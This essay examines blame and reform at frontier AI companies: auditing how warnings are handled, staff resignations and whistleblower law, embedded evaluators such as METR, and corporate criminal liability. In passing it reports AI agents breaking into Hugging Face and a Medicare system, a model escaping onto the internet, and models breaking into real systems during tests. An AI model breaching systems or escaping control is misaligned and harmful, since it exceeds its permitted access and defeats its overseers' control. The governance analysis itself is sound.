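A study might follow five frontier AI companies for two years and measure how they respond to ambiguous safety warnings. Every three months, auditors would draw 25 warnings at random from each company's logs and internal messages, for a total of 200 per company. They would remove names and dates, then ask independent experts to judge whether each warning reached someone with the power to stop the work, and whether that person investigated it before letting the work continue. The experts would judge every company against the same fixed standard, so the study could detect a failing that all five shared.

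The auditors would also record whether each warning arose in a quiet period or in the weeks after a rival's launch. Suppose one company acts on 80 per cent of warnings in quiet periods but only 40 per cent after a rival's launch, while another acts on 60 per cent in both. If half the warnings arise in each kind of period, both companies average 60 per cent. But if the first company's rate falls after every rival's launch, it has a stable tendency to become careless under pressure.

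Small samples could easily mislead the researchers. If companies act on about 60 per cent of warnings, two sets of 25 warnings would need to differ by about 27 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 100 warnings in each set, a difference of about 14 points would be enough.

Studying changes of personnel would help to separate a company's character from that of its managers. In a 2003 study of executives who moved between companies, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar found that some of a company's investment and financing habits depended on who was in charge. AI researchers could do the same with safety leads, who also change employers. If a team becomes careless when its lead leaves, and the lead's new team becomes careful, the lead probably made the difference. If the old team soon returns to its usual record under a new lead, the company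 is more likely the cause.

Warnings differ in seriousness, however, and a company may never record the ones it ignores. With the board's permission, auditors could plant some realistic warnings and track what happened to them, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. Staff would have to know that such tests occur, which might make them more careful. If so, the results would make the company look better than it was before the study, but the tests would also have improved it with little effort.

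The study would still not show why a company ignored a warning. To distinguish recklessness from negligence, auditors would need to ask the people responsible what they knew about the risk and why they thought it worth taking. They should ask within a few days of the decision, before anyone knows how it turned out.

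## Correction by staff, auditors and the law

Auditors who ask staff what they knew about a risk will get some guarded answers, because anyone who admits to knowing may be blamed. Some staff may prefer to blame the company, hoping that this clears them. But blaming one party more does not make another less to blame. If two people push a stranger's car off a cliff, each is fully to blame, whether or not the other is caught. Collins treats a company's fault as distinct from the faults of its members, so a critic can blame OpenAI for the break-in at Hugging Face and still ask what each person at OpenAI did.

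Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that if people could blame only individuals, an organisation could divide up its work so that everyone involved had a decent excuse. A company can also make amends in ways its employees can't alone, such as by compensating victims or rewriting a procedure. Services Australia needed to hear about the Medicare breach from OpenAI, whoever was responsible for the delay.

Leaders are responsible for the arrangements they set up or kept, including reporting lines and bonuses, and for what they chose not to find out. An executive who never worked on the model can therefore deserve more blame for a reckless launch than the engineer who released it. The engineer is still responsible for carrying out the launch, but how much blame they deserve depends on what they knew and what they would have risked by refusing. People who merely went along, Fricker's "passengers", deserve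 less blame than those who pushed for the launch. That someone else would have done the job is a weak excuse, just as a getaway driver can't escape conviction by proving that the gang had another driver ready.

Dissenters are harder to judge. A stowaway, in Fricker's sense, does not share the group's bad commitment but may still do some of the group's work. Suppose a researcher says at every meeting that the next model is too dangerous, then trains it anyway. Her objections count in her favour, particularly if she suffers for making them, but she is still helping to build the model. A safety tester who objects has a better defence, as long as the testing makes the model safer and not just easier to sell.

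### Speaking up and refusing

An employee who speaks up usually gives up less than one who leaves, and keeps access to information and decision-makers. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. But 不懂经's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, in which staff described leaders who listened earnestly, promised changes and then did not make them. That sounds like inferential inertia, although people who left are also the most likely to feel that nobody acted on what they said.

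Speaking up can also be risky. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and of violating clear policies on sensitive information, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. He had been METR's technical contact at the company. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's norms at the time. They also warn that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

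Outsiders can't tell who is right. Any company must be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential material, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish. But whether or not the dismissals were fair, many employees will avoid useful conversations with evaluators, as well as improper ones, if they don't know which are allowed. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help in either case.

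An employee can also stay and refuse a particular piece of work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's military contract, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise that lasted nearly seven years. Refusal works best when many people refuse at once and the company can't easily replace them. If only one engineer refuses to train a model, a colleague will probably do it instead.

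### Coxon's resignation and Bengio's call

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, in a post that *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and had been at Anthropic for about four months. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026) reports that he left two months before any of his shares vested, and that the post soon had more than 115 million views. He urged other researchers to stop putting their heads down and to "call for different conditions".

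An article in Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon for offering no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring a warning, and for proposing no new law. This criticism is reasonable for any claim that a particular decision was reckless. It matters less for his claim that Anthropic's staff know the danger and race anyway, which Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks largely confirmed.

A month later the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked others to leave too. In an open letter to researchers published by the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) writes that safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledges that staff have "real reasons to continue", above all their access to information and resources, and says he is not judging those who stay. He admits that he had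 long talked himself out of worrying about his own research. Bengio has an interest in researchers leaving, since he invites readers to join groups like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. But without such groups, safety researchers who leave a company may have nowhere to continue their work.

### The case for staying

The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, so it loses its best critics. Halberstadt (2026) applies much the same reasoning to AI companies in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*. Plenty of talented engineers want these jobs, so a company will quickly replace anyone who leaves, probably with someone just as able who does not care about catastrophic risk.

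In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues more broadly against "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies should stop even if their rivals don't and that worried employees should quit. He would prefer a worldwide pause. If governments don't agree on one, he thinks the best plan is for the most safety-minded companies to stay ahead, then use their lead for safety research just before reckless rivals catch up. That plan depends on good safety teams at the leading companies.

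The plan also needs companies that will spend their lead on safety when the time comes, so Alexander's argument rests on their character. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the plan amounts to the "good guys" building dangerous AI as fast as they can. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander accepts that safety-minded companies may fail to pause when they should. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals do, which makes this risk hard to dismiss. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the plan would suffer if everyone followed the advice to quit, but doubts that a few more resignations would hurt it.

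The disagreement narrows if we separate safety staff from those who make models more capable. Suppose a team has 20 serious faults to find in a year, a careful tester finds 60 per cent of them and a replacement would find 50. If the tester leaves, the company misses two more faults. If a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves and the company hires someone equally good, the next model arrives at about the same time with the same faults. Halberstadt's argument is therefore a good reason for the tester to stay but gives Coxon much less reason to. (Coxon's colleagues did lose a potential ally in meetings.)

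### What departures have achieved

Fortune (2026) reported that politicians of both American parties responded to Coxon's resignation within about 48 hours, and that none of four earlier resignations had produced a similar response. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public interest that grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

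The next resignation may not have the same effect. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February 2026, some of them very publicly, with far less effect. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks Coxon's post spread because the break-in at Hugging Face and other events had already made people take AI more seriously.

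The attention also did not quickly lead to legislation. A week after the post, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections. It is hard to trace any change in the companies to the resignation either. OpenAI paused training later that month, but its stated reason was a model's escape onto the internet.

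There is even less evidence that departures make companies more reckless. After Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the company broke up the team they had led, which fits Hirschman's warning. But Leike had resigned because he thought safety was already losing priority, so the team may not have been restraining the company much. Fewer safety critics had publicly left Anthropic than OpenAI, and Anthropic's models still broke into real systems during tests. Two companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and nobody can know which launches the departed staff would have stopped if they had stayed.

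In 2023, OpenAI's staff brought Sam Altman back by threatening to resign en masse. This is the clearest case of staff changing a company's course, though an uncomfortable one for people who favour caution. The staff succeeded because the company could not replace them all and because they made a specific demand before anyone left. Halberstadt therefore recommends that safety staff publish their "red lines" before taking a job, and coordinate if they resign. Like one of Holton's resolutions, a published red line is harder to abandon after two years of friendly colleagues and rising share prices. It also lets the company know in advance which decisions would make staff leave.

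### Protection for people who report

Legal protection would make speaking up less risky, but ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous AI model may break no law. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of shares at risk by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law offered him little protection.

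California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. A developer of frontier models may not punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger involves no breach of the law. Those employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

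The Act's protection still has wide gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Coxon worked on pretraining and told the public, and either fact would probably have excluded him from protection. Korbak did have a safety job, but the Act does not cover reports to private organisations such as METR. The Act also defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a launch and raising concerns about children. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against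 a male employee, which she denies. Concerns like hers would rarely meet the Act's definition.

Federal proposals were still pending in August 2026. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. Whistleblowers could end up worse off unless the final text kept or replaced California's protections. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

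### Evaluators inside the company

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that many former colleagues feel trapped, because less conscientious people might replace them if they stop, but they could be taking part in enormous harm if they continue. He thinks outsiders must be able to see what happens inside AI companies, since a company could lose control of its models without the public ever knowing.

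The two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have now given evaluators access. Anthropic announced its arrangement in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI announced its own in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six people from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they see | Much of what an employee can see | What each organisation's agreed scope covers |
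| What they may publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto | Their own findings |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, and it can ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's arrangement also resolves one concern in the letter from its three dismissed researchers, that the company would use their firing as an excuse to stop working with METR.

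The effect of these terms will depend on how the companies use them. A company can use redactions to protect the public, by removing the details of a security flaw, or to protect itself, by removing the name of the team that ignored the flaw. Delays raise a similar problem, because a warning about a model is much less useful a month after its launch. Evaluators could guard against both problems by stating how much a company removed and how long it made them wait. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving a company's board the unredacted report even when the public gets a shorter one, which would also help directors who otherwise depend on executives for information.

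Auditors may also lack independence from the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between a company and its auditor. Someone who goes straight from Anthropic to METR knows where to look for problems but might be reluctant to accuse old friends. Evaluators also have a reason to soften their criticism if the company can end their access.

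Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have a mixed record. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had identified many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. METR can't make a company do anything, so it can't correct a vice by itself, though it can reveal one.

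Revealing a fault sometimes corrects it. If METR's staff had been talking to both of the OpenAI teams that noticed something wrong in May and July 2026, they might have connected the two observations before the agents reached Hugging Face. That would have helped because the fault was that knowledge was split between the teams. Revealing a danger helps much less if leaders already know about it and have decided to accept it. An evaluator can then only tell people with power over them, such as directors, customers or a court.

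### Whose mind is the company's?

A court can convict a company only for an offence, not for bad character, and most serious offences require a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness. Judges must therefore decide whose state of mind counts as the company's.

Under the "directing mind" rule, only the state of mind of the people at the top counts as the company's. In the leading case, Tesco v Nattrass, a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced-price packets and put out full-price ones, and the shop's manager failed to notice. The House of Lords acquitted Tesco in 1971 because the manager of one of its hundreds of shops was not its directing mind. Collins notes that the rule remains dominant in Australian criminal law, and objects that the character of junior staff can determine much of what a company does. The rule also favours large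 companies most, because their leaders are furthest from the work. In 2023 Britain relaxed it for economic crimes, so that a company can also be liable for what its senior managers do.

American federal courts go much further, and generally hold a company responsible for a crime that any employee commits at work partly for its benefit. Some have also added together what different employees know. In 1987 an appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. A customer had used several smaller cheques at a time to withdraw more than $10,000, and the trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew. Under that rule, a lab whose three engineers each knew one part of a danger would count as knowing all of it, which seems too harsh. Many later courts have refused to infer a guilty intention by combining what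 several innocent people knew.

Under section 12.3 of Australia's federal Criminal Code, prosecutors can attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company without finding a guilty individual. They can do this by proving that its "corporate culture" encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or the relevant part of it, which is very close to what philosophers mean by ethos. But prosecutors have rarely used the provision. Culture is hard to prove, and Parliament excluded the Code's corporate rules from much of financial services law.

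The Medicare breach suggests another difficulty, because the Code normally requires an employee, agent or officer of the company to have carried out the criminal act. An AI agent is software and probably not an "agent" in the legal sense. A prosecutor might therefore have to find a person whose own conduct was criminal before a court could consider OpenAI's culture.

### Reading a mind from a system

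The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant proposes that courts infer a company's state of mind from its systems. If a company keeps running a process that predictably produces a certain result, a court can infer that it intends that result, much as a mousetrap is evidence that somebody wants to catch mice. On this approach, a lab that routinely sends safety alerts to an inbox nobody reads can't defend itself by saying that no executive meant to ignore them.

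In 2024 the High Court of Australia decided Productivity Partners v ACCC, a case that suited her theory well. A college had paid recruiters to enrol students on courses funded by government loans, and knew that some recruiters behaved badly. It had protected students by phoning them to check their enrolment and by withdrawing inactive students before they owed any money. In 2015, when enrolments were falling, it dropped both safeguards. Enrolments and profits rose, and many people ended up in debt for courses they never took. The Court upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably, and also upheld the personal liability of the executive who had served as acting chief executive.

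Some of the judges drew on Bant's work, but the Court did not need to adopt her theory as a general rule, because people in charge knew about the risk when they removed the safeguards. The case was a civil one about consumer protection, and judges may be more cautious in criminal cases. Bant's approach works best where someone designed a process or decided to keep it. If a bad process developed by accident and nobody has noticed what it does, calling its results intentional seems wrong, though the company may well be negligent.

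### Punishing character

Other legal scholars want courts to consider a company's character directly. Pamela Bucy proposed in 1991 that a company should be guilty only if its ethos encouraged the crime. This would protect a careful company from conviction for one rogue employee's crime, which American law does not reliably do. But jurors would have to judge the ethos from documents and testimony that the company largely controls.

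William Laufer has suggested comparing the company with others of similar size and structure. If an average company of that kind would have known about the danger, the court treats this one as having known. This test is sensible in most industries, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI. If all of them ignored the same danger, a court using the test would clear them all. It would do better to compare them with companies in aviation or nuclear power.

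Mihailis Diamantis argues that courts should order a convicted company to repair whatever led it to offend, instead of fining it. Shareholders, including many who had no say in the offence, bear the cost of a fine, and a rich company can treat it as a business expense. His proposal fits his view of character as a tendency to behave in certain ways, because a court can check whether behaviour has changed without asking what the company feels.

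European regulators have tried to shape culture before anything goes wrong. Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies commit to promoting "a healthy risk culture". Signs of such a culture include leaders who explain the safety rules to staff, rewards for caution, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. Companies can easily coach employees on their answers, but employees are at least in a position to know whether they can speak up. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against people who take safety information to the authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code and xAI only the safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, under which the European Commission can fine them up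 to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

### Reform by order

American courts sometimes order companies to reform under a monitor. The power company PG&E is a discouraging example. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. After a jury convicted the company of breaking safety rules and obstructing the investigation, a court appointed a monitor and put PG&E on probation for five years from January 2017. During the probation its equipment started the Camp Fire, and PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. William Alsup, the judge supervising the probation, even barred the company from paying dividends until it met its duty to clear trees from its power lines. He called PG&E "a continuing menace to California" when the probation ended in 2022.

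Court supervision evidently did not make PG&E a careful company, although the company might have started even more fires without it. Five years was also too short for a monitor to make up for decades of neglected power lines and a long drought.

The Teamsters, an American union with long-standing links to organised crime, changed more. Under a settlement in 1989, court-appointed officials could remove corrupt leaders, whereas most corporate monitors can only recommend and report. Members also gained the right to elect their national leaders directly. Hundreds of people lost their positions or their membership. The supervision lasted more than 25 years, and most observers think it greatly reduced the influence of organised crime. The case suggests that an order can change a bad institution if it changes both the people and the structure, and lasts long enough.

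Monitors' reports are often secret, so it is hard to say how well monitors usually do. In 2012 the bank HSBC accepted a monitor for five years after admitting that it had failed to stop drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts. A judge later tried to release one of the monitor's reports, but an appeals court kept it sealed.

The greatest risk is what the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec calls "cosmetic compliance", in which a company hires compliance officers, trains everyone and writes excellent policies without changing a single decision. Laufer adds that such a programme can work like insurance, since leaders who expect it to protect them in court may worry less about what their staff do. At an AI company, a monitor who counted completed safety reviews might record many without ever learning whether any had delayed a launch.

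A judge could reduce this risk by ordering the company to achieve results rather than produce paperwork. The monitor might plant realistic warnings among the company's safety alerts and trace a random sample of real ones, as auditors could when studying a company's character. Supervision would end only after two consecutive years in which nearly all of these warnings reached someone with the power to stop the work, and that person investigated them. Even staff who cared only about passing the test would have to handle real warnings properly, because they couldn't tell which were planted.
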